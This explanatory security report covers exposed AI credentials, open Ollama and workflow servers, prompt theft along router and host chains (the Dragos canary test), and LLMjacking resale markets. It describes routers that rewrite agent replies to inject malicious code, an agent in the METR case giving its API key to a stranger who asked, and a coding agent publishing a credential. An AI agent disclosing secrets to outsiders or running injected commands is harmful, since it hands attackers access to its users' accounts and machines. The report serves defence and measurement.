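Ayrey's team confirmed that each credential worked by trying it on the service it belonged to. The team then looked only at information such as the size of a database, without opening files or records.

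Many of the credentials give access to nothing important. The scan found 8,594 working database logins, but most of the databases appear from their names to be tutorials and side projects, and the median size for one common type was 2.8 megabytes. The more serious leaks included 223 GitHub tokens that could be used to change any code their owners had access to, including some in software that millions of people run.

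Another 1,926 were administrator keys for Firebase databases, which skip the access rules altogether.

Ayrey also mentions a credential that led to 393 gigabytes of personal data on an estimated 3.7% of the world's population, or about 300 million people. He left the details for a later article, so this claim is hard to assess.

One key leaked in an unusual way, through a chatbot conversation. Someone had pasted in code containing a working key to a Brazilian lending company's Amazon cloud account. The conversation became part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats that people copied about 18 times. The company couldn't have removed every copy even if it had known about them, but revoking the key would have made the key useless in all of them.

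### Deleted but not revoked

Developers often skip that step. David Schmidt, Sebastian Schrittwieser and Edgar Weippl unpacked 10,331 Android and iPhone apps for *Leaky Apps*, a paper presented at the security conference CCS in October 2025, and searched the apps' files for anything that looked like a secret. According to netidee's *Distinguished Paper Award at CCS* (2025), they found 26,380 candidates, which simple filters reduced to 10,164. When the researchers tried these on the services they belonged to, 416 worked.

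Fewer than 2% of the original candidates were usable, which is a good reason to distrust counts of untested keys. The 416 usable keys were for 65 different services, only some of them AI services. Thirteen of the keys, for code-sharing sites, gave access to 2,440 private code repositories.

The researchers also compared apps from 2023 with their 2024 versions. According to the University of Vienna, developers who had removed a secret from the new version frequently hadn't revoked it, so anyone who kept the old version still had a working key. Some developers may not have known this, while others may have left the key active deliberately because revoking it would break the app for customers who hadn't updated.

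The researchers emailed the developers, and 77 replied. Thirteen had already fixed the problem, two already knew about it, and one said a fix would cost too much.

Deleting a key may not disable it immediately. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) reports ten tests for Aikido, another security company. In each test, Leon created a Google key, deleted it, and kept sending requests with it until they stopped working. The deleted keys kept working for 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16, although Google's website stated that a deleted key could no longer make requests.

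A deleted Google API key can keep working for a while because Google's servers don't all register the deletion at once. A thief who keeps trying the key will sometimes reach a server that still accepts it. Google's new Gemini keys stopped working about a minute after deletion. Google first closed Leon's report with no plan to fix the problem, then reopened it on 22 May 2026 as a highest-priority bug.

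## How many self-hosted AI services are open to the internet?

Google, Alibaba and others publish models that anyone can download, so a small team can run one itself without a model provider or its API keys. The team then has to protect its own server, as it would with a vector database it had installed.

Ollama is one of the most popular programs for self-hosting AI models. It downloads models, runs them and answers requests from other software. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on until the owner changes a setting, and that it requires no login. An owner who wants to use it from another computer may open it to the whole internet by mistake. Strangers can then send prompts and add or delete models.

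Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) claims instead that Ollama accepts outside connections by default. Cornelißen cites Ollama's own documentation, which is the better authority.

An open Ollama server usually exposes less data than an open chat database, because Ollama doesn't store conversations. But prompts pass through the server's memory, and the data security company Cyera found a flaw that let strangers copy parts of it, including other users' prompts, system prompts and API keys. Ollama has since released a fix.

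*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) explains that Ollama can also forward prompts to models that run in the cloud. A stranger who finds a server set up this way can use the owner's cloud account without seeing a key.

Many teams add a chat front end such as Open WebUI, which holds user accounts, chat histories and the keys for any paid provider the team has connected. Workflow builders such as Flowise and n8n connect a model to email, databases and other services. Because they need a credential for each one, workflow builders can be the most damaging kind of AI service to leave open.

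### Intruder's scan

Intruder, which sells software that checks companies for exposed systems, published the broadest recent survey of self-hosted AI services. When a website gets the certificate it needs for HTTPS, the issuer records the site's name in a public log. Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* describes how Intruder searched these logs for names that suggest AI, including those of popular self-hosted products. Intruder found just over 2 million hosts with about 1 million reachable services. Not all of these services run AI, since the researchers chose the hosts by name alone.

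Intruder counted how many copies of four programs it could reach and how many were open without a login:

| Program | Reachable | Open without a login | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Over 5,200 | 1,652 | 31% |
| Langflow (workflow builder) | Over 300 | 25 | About 8% |
| Flowise (workflow builder) | Over 2,650 | 92 | About 3% |
| Open WebUI (chat front end) | Over 12,000 | 24 | 0.2% |

Marr also mentions exposed n8n servers but gives no count.

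Ollama stands out because it has no login to turn on. Users have asked for one since October 2023, according to *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) by LeakIX, which runs a search engine for exposed services. A volunteer wrote a working login in 2024, but Ollama's founder declined it and advised owners to run a proxy, a second program that checks a password before passing requests to Ollama. LeakIX found 12,269 servers without a login, so thousands of owners don't follow this advice. LeakIX concludes that nobody does, but its count would not include servers behind a password-protected proxy.

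According to Intruder's article in The Hacker News, its researchers sent "Hello" to every Ollama server that listed a connected model, and 31% answered. The 31% is the share that answered a prompt, not the share without a login, since a server that lists its models to a stranger is already open. Many of the servers that didn't answer were probably just as open, but may have been too slow or had too little memory to run the model.

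The researchers also found 518 models on these servers that connected to well-known paid models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One server can offer several models, so the number of servers with paid models is probably lower. Marr doesn't report how many of the 518 answered.

Some replies to "Hello" suggested what the server was for. One chatbot offered help with anxiety and sleep problems, and another described itself as part of a company's cloud management system. Marr concludes that some servers were clearly designed to process sensitive medical data. The replies can't show whether a server holds anyone's records, and the researchers decided on ethical grounds not to look further.

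Fewer workflow builders were open, but they were potentially more dangerous. The 92 Flowise servers belonged to organizations in government, marketing, finance and other sectors. One server exposed all the workflows of a chatbot service, including the personalities set up for its business customers, and a list of stored credentials. Flowise hid the credentials' values, but an attacker could have used the tools connected to them or changed what the chatbots told people.

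Marr also found sexual chatbots built on Anthropic's Claude models that exposed large numbers of personal conversations and revealed API keys in plain text. These appear to be wrapper apps, unlike most of the Ollama servers.

Unpatched software was common too. Over 90% of sampled servers running one AI tool, which Marr doesn't name, had serious known flaws. When the researchers checked again a week later, none of the servers had a fix for a flaw that had just been discovered. Marr calls AI infrastructure more exposed than any other software Intruder has investigated, but gives no figures for other software.

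### Why the Ollama counts differ

Published counts of Ollama servers on the internet range from about 1,100 to about 300,000. Cyera published the highest count without explaining in its advisory where the number came from, so that count deserves little weight.

Most of the other counts also come from companies that sell security products or data. Censys, which scans the whole internet and sells the results, published its count in *Ollama Drama* (2025). It also worked on *Silent Brothers* with SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne. Insecure Stack's newsletter article *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* and Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* both used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Cornelißen reports the latest count, by the security company Rapid7.

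| Source | When | Ollama servers | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS | Over 293 days | 175,108 | Every host seen at least once |
| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | April 2026 | Over 25,000 | Hosts listed in Shodan |
| Censys | One day, September 2025 | 21,100 | Hosts in its own scan |
| Censys, filtered | The same day | 10,600 | The same, without suspected decoys |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | 12,269 | Servers in its own scan with no login |
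| Cornelißen (Rapid7) | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 | Open servers in a scan |
| Marr (Intruder) | Published May 2026 | Over 5,200 | Servers found through AI-related names |
| Cisco | 2025 | 1,139 | Servers found through Shodan |

SentinelLABS's total is so large mainly because it adds up 293 days of scans. A host that was open for one afternoon counts as much as one that was open throughout, and 36% of the hosts appeared only once. Many were on home networks, where a machine's internet address can change, so some machines may be counted several times. About 23,000 hosts accounted for 76% of all sightings, and that 23,000 is close to the number that Censys and Shodan listed at one time. The 175,000 and 25,000 figures are compatible because the first is roughly how many addresses had an open Ollama server at some point, and the second is roughly how many had one at about the same time.

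Elzer and colleagues cite another long-running study, by Xu and colleagues, which found 152,137 over 362 days. Reports of such totals therefore have to include the number of days.

Decoy servers that security researchers run to catch attackers inflate the counts too. Censys became suspicious because more than half of the hosts it found were in one Amazon network. Over 70% of the Amazon hosts ran 49 or more services, whereas no host at the German hosting company Hetzner ran more than 26. Leaving out hosts with more than 45 services cut the total from 21,100 to 10,600.

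That filter removes only decoys that imitate many services at once. Elzer and colleagues ran four decoys that imitated only Ollama, which would have passed it. The decoys listed fake models and waited before answering, as a real server does while it loads a model. The better version could also answer simple prompts by repeating a phrase or doing a sum. A reply to "Hello" is therefore weak evidence that a server is real.

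Counting only servers that reply still shrinks the numbers a great deal. Censys asked each of the 10,600 servers two questions, and about 1,500 (14%) answered at least one. Cisco asked a simple question and got an answer from 214 of 1,139 servers (19%). Marr sees a rising trend from Cisco's 19% to Intruder's 31%, but the rise could come entirely from which servers they tested. Cisco's total included servers with no model running, which can't answer, while Intruder tested only servers that listed a model.

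The counts also depend on how researchers search. Over a quarter of the servers Censys found used a port (the numbered channel on which a program receives requests) other than Ollama's standard one, so a search of the standard port alone would miss them. Intruder's search by name misses any server without a name of its own, which is probably the main reason its count is so low. The counts also differ on which country has the most servers. LeakIX puts the United States first, with Germany fourth at 1,364 servers. Insecure Stack gives Germany 3,550, behind China and the United States, and Rapid7 puts Germany first with 1,306.

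### Is the number growing?

Insecure Stack's count of 25,000 is about 22 times Cisco's count of 1,139 from seven months earlier. Shodan's indexing or the details of the search probably explain nearly all of the difference, because Censys found 21,100 in the same month that Cisco published its count. Insecure Stack infers that the number rose 22-fold, though it allows that better indexing by Shodan explains some of the increase. In September 2026 Elzer and colleagues found nearly 20,000 in Shodan, fewer than in April.

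Repeated counts by a single company are a better guide to growth. Censys (2026) reports that exposed AI infrastructure of all kinds grew 63% in nine months, or about 90% a year. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that exposed industrial control systems grew only 4%. The AI total may include more decoys each year, since interest in attacks on AI systems is also growing.

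### An academic baseline from 2025

In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) used FOFA, a search engine similar to Shodan, to look for 15 programs for running or using language models. They found 320,102 services as of 20 April 2025, including 155,423 of Ollama and 37,242 of Open WebUI. The total also includes 24,531 copies of Jupyter Notebook, a general programming tool that many people use for work unrelated to language models. The researchers are from a Chinese university and have no security product to sell.

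The researchers then sent requests without a login to a random sample of each program's servers. Of the 384 Ollama servers sampled, 309 (80%) responded to at least one kind of request, 289 (75%) listed their models and 220 (57%) produced text. Only 2 of the 381 Open WebUI servers (0.5%) responded to any request. Intruder found a similar difference between the two programs a year later using a different method, so this is one of the more reliable findings in this area.

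The absolute numbers are harder to believe. If 57% of 155,423 servers produced text, about 89,000 would have answered a stranger's prompt in April 2025. Five months later, Censys found about 1,500. Censys may have missed some slow servers that didn't answer in time, but a sixtyfold difference suggests that many entries on FOFA's list were not separate, real servers. More than 6,000 of the services shared a single web domain, which used only two internet addresses. Hou and colleagues attribute such clusters to automated hosting, though the clusters could also be decoys.

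Some results for individual requests are odd too. Only 9 of the 384 servers reported their version number, one of the simplest things to ask for, yet 109 responded to a request to delete a model. The researchers suggest that owners had locked down the version request. An owner seems unlikely to do that and leave deletion open, so the test itself may have been faulty. The researchers state that they sent only harmless requests, so the servers presumably didn't delete anything in response. The team has since published a journal version, *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2026).

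### From servers to companies

The Mysterium VPN count of 36,769 that Paganini reported in September 2026 covers AI endpoints in general, so it can't be compared directly with the Ollama figures. Of these endpoints, 2% had a login gate, but the other 98% weren't necessarily open. Programs such as Open WebUI can be protected without such a gate because they normally show their login page to any visitor and check the password afterwards.

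The evidence suggests that about 8,000 to 25,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet at any one time in 2025 and 2026, depending on how many decoys are in the count. At least several thousand have probably let strangers in. Rapid7 found signs of outside access, such as models that strangers had added, on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers in its data. These signs are better evidence that a server is real than a reply to a greeting, because a simple decoy wouldn't normally show one visitor the changes another had made.

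None of the counts gives the share of small AI companies affected, because scans rarely identify a server's owner. SentinelLABS couldn't determine the type of network for 16% to 19% of its hosts. LeakIX says the servers it found are not hobby projects on home networks, but the four largest hosting companies it lists account for only a third of them, and hobbyists rent servers too. Insecure Stack sampled 254 servers in the EU and found signs of both hobbyist and commercial owners. One of the three most common models was too small to be much use in a commercial product, while some servers ran models in formats that need expensive data-center chips. Between 8% and 12% of the sampled servers had a model loaded at each check.

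Even if researchers knew who owned every exposed server, they would still need to know how many small AI companies run their own servers to calculate what share of them are exposed. Scans can't supply that total because they don't detect well-protected servers. Most wrapper apps wouldn't appear in an Ollama count either, because they don't run a model themselves.

A survey could measure the share by starting with a list of companies and checking each one's systems. The iPhone study by Gao and colleagues came closer to this because it began with a random sample of apps.

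## What happens to prompts after they leave the app?

A wrapper's developer sends every user's messages to at least one other company, and often to several. The developer's server sends the request to a router, which picks a model provider to run the chosen model. Such a provider is usually called a host, especially when it runs downloadable models made by others. A reseller may sit between the router and the host, buying model access and reselling it at a low price. 302.ai, whose open bucket held 17.6 million files, is one such reseller.

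### Why each company can read the prompt

Suppose the wellness app sends its user's message about panic attacks through a router. The app uses HTTPS, but HTTPS protects a single connection between two computers, so it has to start again at each company:

1. The developer's server encrypts the request and sends it to the router.
2. The router decrypts the request, because the developer's API key, the name of the model and the user's message are all inside it. It checks the key, chooses a host and swaps in its own key for that host.
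3. The router encrypts the new request and sends it on. If it goes to a reseller, the reseller repeats the previous step.
4. The host decrypts the request, because the model needs the words in order to answer them.

The reply comes back through the same companies, so each can log both sides of the conversation. Anyone who breaks into one of them may be able to read both.

Only the host needs to read the message. If the app encrypted the message separately for the host, a router could forward it without reading it, and a few services work this way. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) covers the normal case, in which the router can read the text and could copy secrets from it or change the reply.

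### What does zero data retention promise?

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a promise not to routinely store prompts and replies after processing a request. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* notes that this promise binds only the company that receives the request, which may not be the last company to handle it. The promise also covers only storage, so a host that keeps it still has the prompt in readable form while the model processes it, and an intruder can copy the prompt then.

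OpenRouter offers three privacy settings. Turning off training avoids providers that train on prompts, but still allows providers that store them. Refusing data collection also excludes providers that may store prompts, but developers have to select this themselves because the default allows collection. The zero data retention (ZDR) setting sends requests only to endpoints with ZDR status (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model). These settings determine which providers can receive prompts, but they can't make a provider follow its own policy.

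### The Dragos experiment

Customers normally can't tell whether a host keeps its promises. Moore, chief research officer at Dragos and creator of the security-testing tool Metasploit, found a way to catch some hosts that break them.

*Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes a canary test in which a researcher's team sent about two million prompts from July to November 2026. The prompts contained fake web links, Amazon cloud (AWS) keys, server passwords and references to private code repositories. The team sent each secret to only one provider, so when someone used a secret, the team could look up the model, router and privacy setting involved.

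Dragos also tried to map the companies behind each service, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. Each request included the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own address. The team sent slightly faulty requests too, because each router wraps the next company's error message in its own, which reveals the chain of companies. Of about 2,000 routes that Dragos traced, several hundred included a system it couldn't identify, and a small developer is unlikely to do better.

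Dragos found that attackers were stealing data from three hosts, whose operators didn't know until Dragos told them. The earliest theft dates from mid-July. In the largest case, attackers stole every request that Dragos sent to one host during a few short windows in late October, including about 200 AWS keys.

Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker copied requests as they arrived. If so, a retention setting could not have protected the prompts, because the attacker had each one before the host could decide whether to keep it. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests had a zero-data-retention (ZDR) flag.

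The attackers tested some keys within hours. They searched the accounts for files and more credentials, then tried to turn on Amazon's AI models and add users of their own. One attacker was still using a key three weeks after Dragos had sent it. Somebody used secrets from two of the hosts together on the same rented server, so one attacker had probably broken into both. Dragos's prompts traveled alongside those of real customers, and the company concludes that the attackers almost certainly copied the customers' prompts as well (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

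Prompts can also be exposed without a break-in. In one marketplace for access to models, each request goes to the seller with the lowest price, and some sellers turned on ordinary request logging and read the prompts they received. These sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, on a Mac in France, took the passwords from two prompts and typed them by hand into a login on Dragos's test server. Dragos also found a router quietly forwarding some of its traffic to this marketplace, so a developer's prompts could end up there even if the developer avoided it. The router's operator told Dragos that the forwarding had stopped.

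### One lab and its links

One Chinese AI lab's systems fetched the planted links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to the lab's models between July and October. For prompts with a "no data collection" or zero data retention (ZDR) flag, the share was about two-thirds. The flags probably didn't cause the higher rate, since flagged prompts may have taken different routes, but they didn't stop the fetching. Prompts sent through American hosts that resell the lab's models also triggered fetches.

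Dragos's own write-up doesn't name the lab. The News International, citing Reuters, reports that Dragos identified it as MiniMax.

송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, reports that OpenRouter emailed users a warning that third parties might have read prompts and replies from MiniMax models. The team's test links were opened 40 to 130 hours after being sent. The delay means somebody had kept the links, since a system that fetched them immediately would not have needed to store anything.

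After 24 days, another link appeared in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy of the rest. A saved list of links would have been enough, though KBY Technologies takes this to mean that the full prompt was stored. The people in the chat may well have been investigating Dragos's complaint.

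MiniMax explained on 24 November that its security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them, including links from ZDR requests. The company has deleted the links and turned this off on the routes it has confirmed. It found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or replies had reached third parties.

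This would account for the fetching and the delays, and perhaps for the link in the chat. But MiniMax still broke its promise by keeping private document links from requests that were supposed to leave nothing behind. Anyone who has such a link can often open the document.

### What the experiment can and can't prove

The use of a planted AWS key shows that somebody read the prompt containing it, and the attempts to add new users rule out an innocent security scan. A fetched link is weaker evidence, because software may open links automatically to check for malware. Dragos also recorded large American providers returning to fetch links, which alone doesn't show that a person read anything.

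Identifying which company leaked a prompt is harder. Dragos knew which host it had chosen, but some routes included systems it couldn't identify, and the prompt could have been stolen at one of those. Comparing many prompts helps, because a leak at a router should affect prompts sent to several hosts.

The experiment doesn't give a leak rate for the whole market. Two hundred keys out of two million prompts is 0.01%, while the rate at the affected host during those windows was 100%. Neither number is a good estimate of an ordinary customer's risk, which would require knowing how many prompts Dragos sent to each host and how much real traffic that host handles. The three breaches are a minimum, since a thief who wants only the conversations and ignores the planted keys triggers no alert.

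Outsiders can't check most of this because Dragos hasn't named the three hosts, but one company, the American host Together AI, has confirmed part of it. It disclosed on 21 November that an outsider had downloaded samples of its customers' prompts, which included five of Dragos's planted credentials.

According to Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, Together AI had collected samples of customer prompts for software testing, mostly on four days in June and July, and kept them in a private store on Hugging Face. An AI coding agent then put a credential for that store into the company's public code on GitHub. Together AI may be one of Dragos's three hosts, since the dates fit the theft in mid-July. Its case shows that a host can save prompts for purposes unrelated to the customer's request.

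### How OpenRouter responded

On 22 November OpenRouter removed three providers, revoked the ZDR status of 125 endpoints and notified customers who might be affected. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) explains that some of the 125 lost their status only as a precaution, and that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company is adapting Dragos's method for regular tests and checking whether providers forward requests to third parties. It will also require validation before it restores an endpoint's ZDR status, which suggests that it had previously relied largely on the providers' own claims.

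Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has confirmed that the three providers OpenRouter removed are the three breached hosts, though the headline of The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) could give that impression. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, relays a social media post that names the removed providers as Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. If the post is right, the two groups probably differ, because Together AI is not on the list. OpenRouter could also have removed a provider for breaking its own data policy, without any theft.

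Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, advised users of three of these models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed and revoke it. Another host, Novita, published a notice about MiniMax requests on its service, and Phala published a preliminary incident report.

### Fireworks AI, Notion and NEAR AI

Fireworks AI runs models for other companies, including Notion, which makes an app for notes and company documents. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Fireworks disclosed its second security incident, which exposed customer data and some chats with Notion's AI assistant. As with 302.ai, many of the people who wrote the chats had probably never heard of the company handling them. Notion is far larger than a typical wrapper developer, so larger companies also face this risk if they send their users' text to a host.

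ZDR would have helped with the Notion chats only if the exposed copies were stored ones. Prompts can also be exposed while a server is processing them, as an incident at NEAR AI shows. The company sells "confidential" processing, which is supposed to keep prompts hidden even from the company running the servers. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), an intruder used a flaw in SGLang, the program that runs the models, to take control of one server. On 8 November the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode.

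The intruder also downloaded account details for about 100 users of an older chat product, along with chat histories and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system without the confidential protection. NEAR AI revoked two customers' API keys that were in logs.

ZDR would have helped in some of these cases and made no difference in others:

| Case | Where the outsider or company got the text | Would ZDR have prevented it, if the company had kept the promise? |
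|---|---|---|
| Largest theft that Dragos found | Requests arriving at the host, by Dragos's inference | No |
| NEAR AI, confidential requests | A server that was processing them | No |
| Together AI | Samples saved for testing | Yes, if the promise covered test samples |
| MiniMax | Links saved in security logs | Yes |
| Marketplace sellers | The sellers' own request logs | Yes, but a seller at home has little reason to keep it |

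### Routers that attack their users

A router can also alter the model's reply. This is most dangerous for an AI agent, which runs commands from that reply. If a router rewrites one of those commands, the agent may run the router's code on the developer's machine.

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 routers in *Your Agent Is Mine*. They bought access to 28 from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into replies. Two used tricks to avoid detection, such as attacking only under certain conditions, so a quick test could have missed them. Seventeen used AWS canary credentials that the researchers had planted, and one took cryptocurrency from a test wallet.

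About 2% of the routers therefore inserted code, and 4% used a secret that had passed through them. These figures are lower bounds for this group, since a router that only reads conversations leaves no trace. The rate for paid routers is very uncertain, because one in 28 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to almost 20%. The researchers looked among cheap sellers and free lists, so the figures don't describe established services such as OpenRouter. According to VPN Central's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data*, the team came from two Californian universities, the security company Fuzzland and the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial.

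Even an honest router can be dangerous if its own supplier isn't safe. The researchers deliberately leaked an OpenAI key, and strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens. The researchers also set up poorly protected decoy services, which handled 2 billion billed tokens. The decoy traffic contained 99 credentials, spread over 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running in a mode that lets it act without asking for approval. An attacker who set up such a decoy would get the same material.

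*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a commentary on the study, explains that an agent can't check whether a command is the one the model wrote, because no major provider signs the commands its models send. In July, a follow-up, *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), tested 400 malicious insertions on four coding agents and found the attacks particularly effective when the agents had the most freedom to act.

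### What can a small developer check?

Dragos recommends that developers read a supplier's policy, choose the host instead of letting the router pick the cheapest, test whether changing a privacy setting changes where requests go, and avoid reseller marketplaces. These steps don't show whether a host deletes prompts or passes them to another company. Planting canary credentials, as Dragos did, can reveal some thefts after they happen.

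Developers who buy directly from the company that runs the model avoid sending prompts through a router or reseller. Dragos calls this the smallest exposure available, although a breach or data-sharing agreement at that company can still expose the prompts. Other developers run their own router using free software. This removes one company from the chain, but they must trust the software. In March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM, a popular router program, that collected credentials.

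Private inference lets an app check which code will read a prompt before sending it. The host runs the model on special hardware that signs a certificate, called an attestation, identifying the exact code that is running. The app compares this with the published code, then encrypts the prompt so that only that code can read it. Routers in between can't read the prompts they pass on. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes similar protection for the router itself, and its prototype blocked all four types of attack in testing.

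An attestation proves which code is running, but the code may have a flaw, as SGLang did at NEAR AI. The technique is still rare. Miller estimates that providers specializing in it process 0.5% or less of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that OpenRouter handles each day, though OpenAI is also testing private inference.

Developers can send less data to whichever supplier they use. The bookkeeping company could remove Dana's password from her support ticket before sending it to a model, and if it missed the password, she could change it. Removing sensitive details works badly for the wellness app, because the user wants to discuss their panic attacks and can't change their health history if it leaks.

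A team can run a model on its own machine, though Dragos thinks this makes sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work. The cheapest complete machine Dragos lists costs $6,950. The team also has to keep strangers off the server, which thousands of Ollama owners have failed to do.

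## Who exploits these openings, and what does it cost?

In March 2026 someone stole an API key from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, and ran models on its account for three weeks. METR (2026) published an unusually full report on the theft.

A METR researcher had used an AI coding tool to build an app for running AI agents. The app was on the researcher's own rented server, behind a Google login. A flaw silently turned the login off, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. METR suspects that the thief found it by watching for names that suggested AI in the public logs of new website certificates, which Intruder also used for its survey. The thief then asked one of the agents for its API key, and the agent gave it.

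Nobody noticed the theft at first because METR's tests use huge numbers of tokens and routinely produce strange errors. The model developer had donated the credits, so there was no alarming bill either. The thief used about $600,000 worth of credits in total.

### Exploited, or only open?

Few of the openings in the earlier sections come with evidence like this.

| Opening | What researchers found | Signs that outsiders exploited it |
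|---|---|---|
| Hosted backends | 16,326 readable Supabase databases, 300 million messages at Chat & Ask AI | None reported |
| Logs and file buckets | Five large cases, including 302.ai and DeepSeek | None reported |
| Vector databases | 406 Chroma databases that gave strangers data | None reported |
| API keys | Working keys in apps, web pages and datasets | Large bills for use the owners never authorized |
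| Self-hosted model servers | 7,675 open Ollama servers in Rapid7's data | Traces of outside access on 4,209 of them |
| Model hosts | Three hosts losing prompts to attackers | Thieves used planted Amazon keys |

Fishbein, of the malware analysis vendor Intezer, reports in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* that strangers had loaded models onto 14 servers running LocalAI, a program similar to Ollama. They were apparently testing whether they could run their own code there. The 14 were about a fifth of the LocalAI servers that the scan confirmed.

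The pattern in the table partly reflects which kinds of misuse leave a trace. Using a stolen key adds to the owner's bill, and a model that a stranger loads stays on the server's list. Copying a database changes nothing, so the owner can learn of it only from an access log, which records who requested what and when.

To show whether strangers read the data, a log has to cover the whole period of exposure, and small teams often have no such log. Many systems also delete old records. With a hosted backend, a stranger's query carries the same public key as the app's own queries, so the developer would have to notice that one address had requested thousands of users' chats.

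In METR's second incident of 2026, an outside researcher reported a bug in a tool for viewing published test results that could expose unpublished data. From its records, METR could tell that attackers probing its systems in May had also tried the tool, but it found no sign that they had discovered the bug. Even so, METR calls a theft "highly unlikely" and doesn't rule it out.

The newsletter article *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* describes a year of informally asking people whether they would know if someone attacked their AI systems. Almost all said no. The article also notes that companies can keep breaches of their AI systems private, which would hide some of the ones they detect.

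### How the market for stolen access works

In May 2024, the cloud security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking for running models on someone else's account or server without permission. Most thieves seem to do it for money, and the business has three stages.

Thieves can get access through open servers, by phishing for developers' logins, or with infostealers. Infostealers are malicious programs, often hidden in pirated games, that copy passwords, session tokens and keys from a computer. Okta searched a free sample of stolen data from 5,871 infected machines and found 24 AI API keys that still worked.

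Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also mentions poisoned software packages. When a developer installs one, it steals the credentials on that machine and spreads into whatever the developer publishes next.

Old leaked keys are worth much less. Fishbein searched files that people had uploaded to VirusTotal, a site that checks files for malware, and found 647 keys. Only three still worked, all of them Gemini keys in Android apps. Fishbein thinks providers search VirusTotal and revoke the keys they find there, though the age of the files would partly explain why so few still worked. Thieves therefore have to act quickly, and Unit 42 has handled cases in which exposed credentials were in use at a reseller within minutes.

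Next, the thief checks whether the credentials work. In the attack that Sysdig described, a script could test credentials for ten AI services without running a real prompt. It sent deliberately faulty requests, and the type of error showed whether the account could use the model. The script also checked whether the account logged prompts, so that the thieves could avoid accounts where the owner might read their prompts. By September 2024 some thieves were switching the logging off instead, according to Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024).

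In the last stage, resale, a reseller collects many stolen keys behind a router like the ones that legitimate apps use. Customers buy credits and send their prompts to the reseller, whose router attaches a stolen key to each request. When one key stops working, the router switches to another. Unit 42 calls these services transfer stations and reports that many advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces.

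*Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes access sold at discounts of 70% to 90%. Resellers finance some of these discounts by opening fake accounts and collecting free trial credits, rather than by using victims' accounts. One such reseller had nearly 900 active users. Kirk, who works for Okta, knows this because the reseller had left part of its own system exposed.

Many buyers of stolen access are ordinary developers who want lower prices, or people in countries where the models aren't available. Sysdig traced one user of stolen Amazon credentials to a Russian university, where they were working on a final-year project about a chatbot. About 95% of the prompts Sysdig recorded in 2024 were role play, most of it sexual. Those prompts came only from thieves who hadn't checked whether the account kept logs, so more careful criminals are missing from the sample.

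### What the honeypots recorded

Three security companies have published results from honeypots, or decoy servers, that imitated AI services.

Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, ran a honeypot for 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026 that imitated common mistakes, such as an Ollama server with no login. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, report 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day. Over 40 days, 35,000 sessions would average 875 a day, so one of the numbers is slightly off.

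Cohen and Fogel use the name Operation Bizarre Bazaar for a scheme in which one business seems to run all three stages. Scanners find open AI services. Typically two to eight hours later, a server tests each service by trying made-up keys, listing the models and judging the quality of the answers. The same small network hosts a marketplace that sells access to more than 30 model providers at 40% to 60% off. At those prices, credits like METR's $600,000 would bring a seller $240,000 to $360,000. They link the marketplace to a person who uses the alias "Hecker", but name no victim whose access it sold.

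The operation accounts for only part of the 35,000 sessions. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from what Cohen and Fogel consider a separate group. This group was looking for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to files, databases and other tools. Cohen and Fogel have not confirmed a link between the group and the operation, and they don't give the operation's share.

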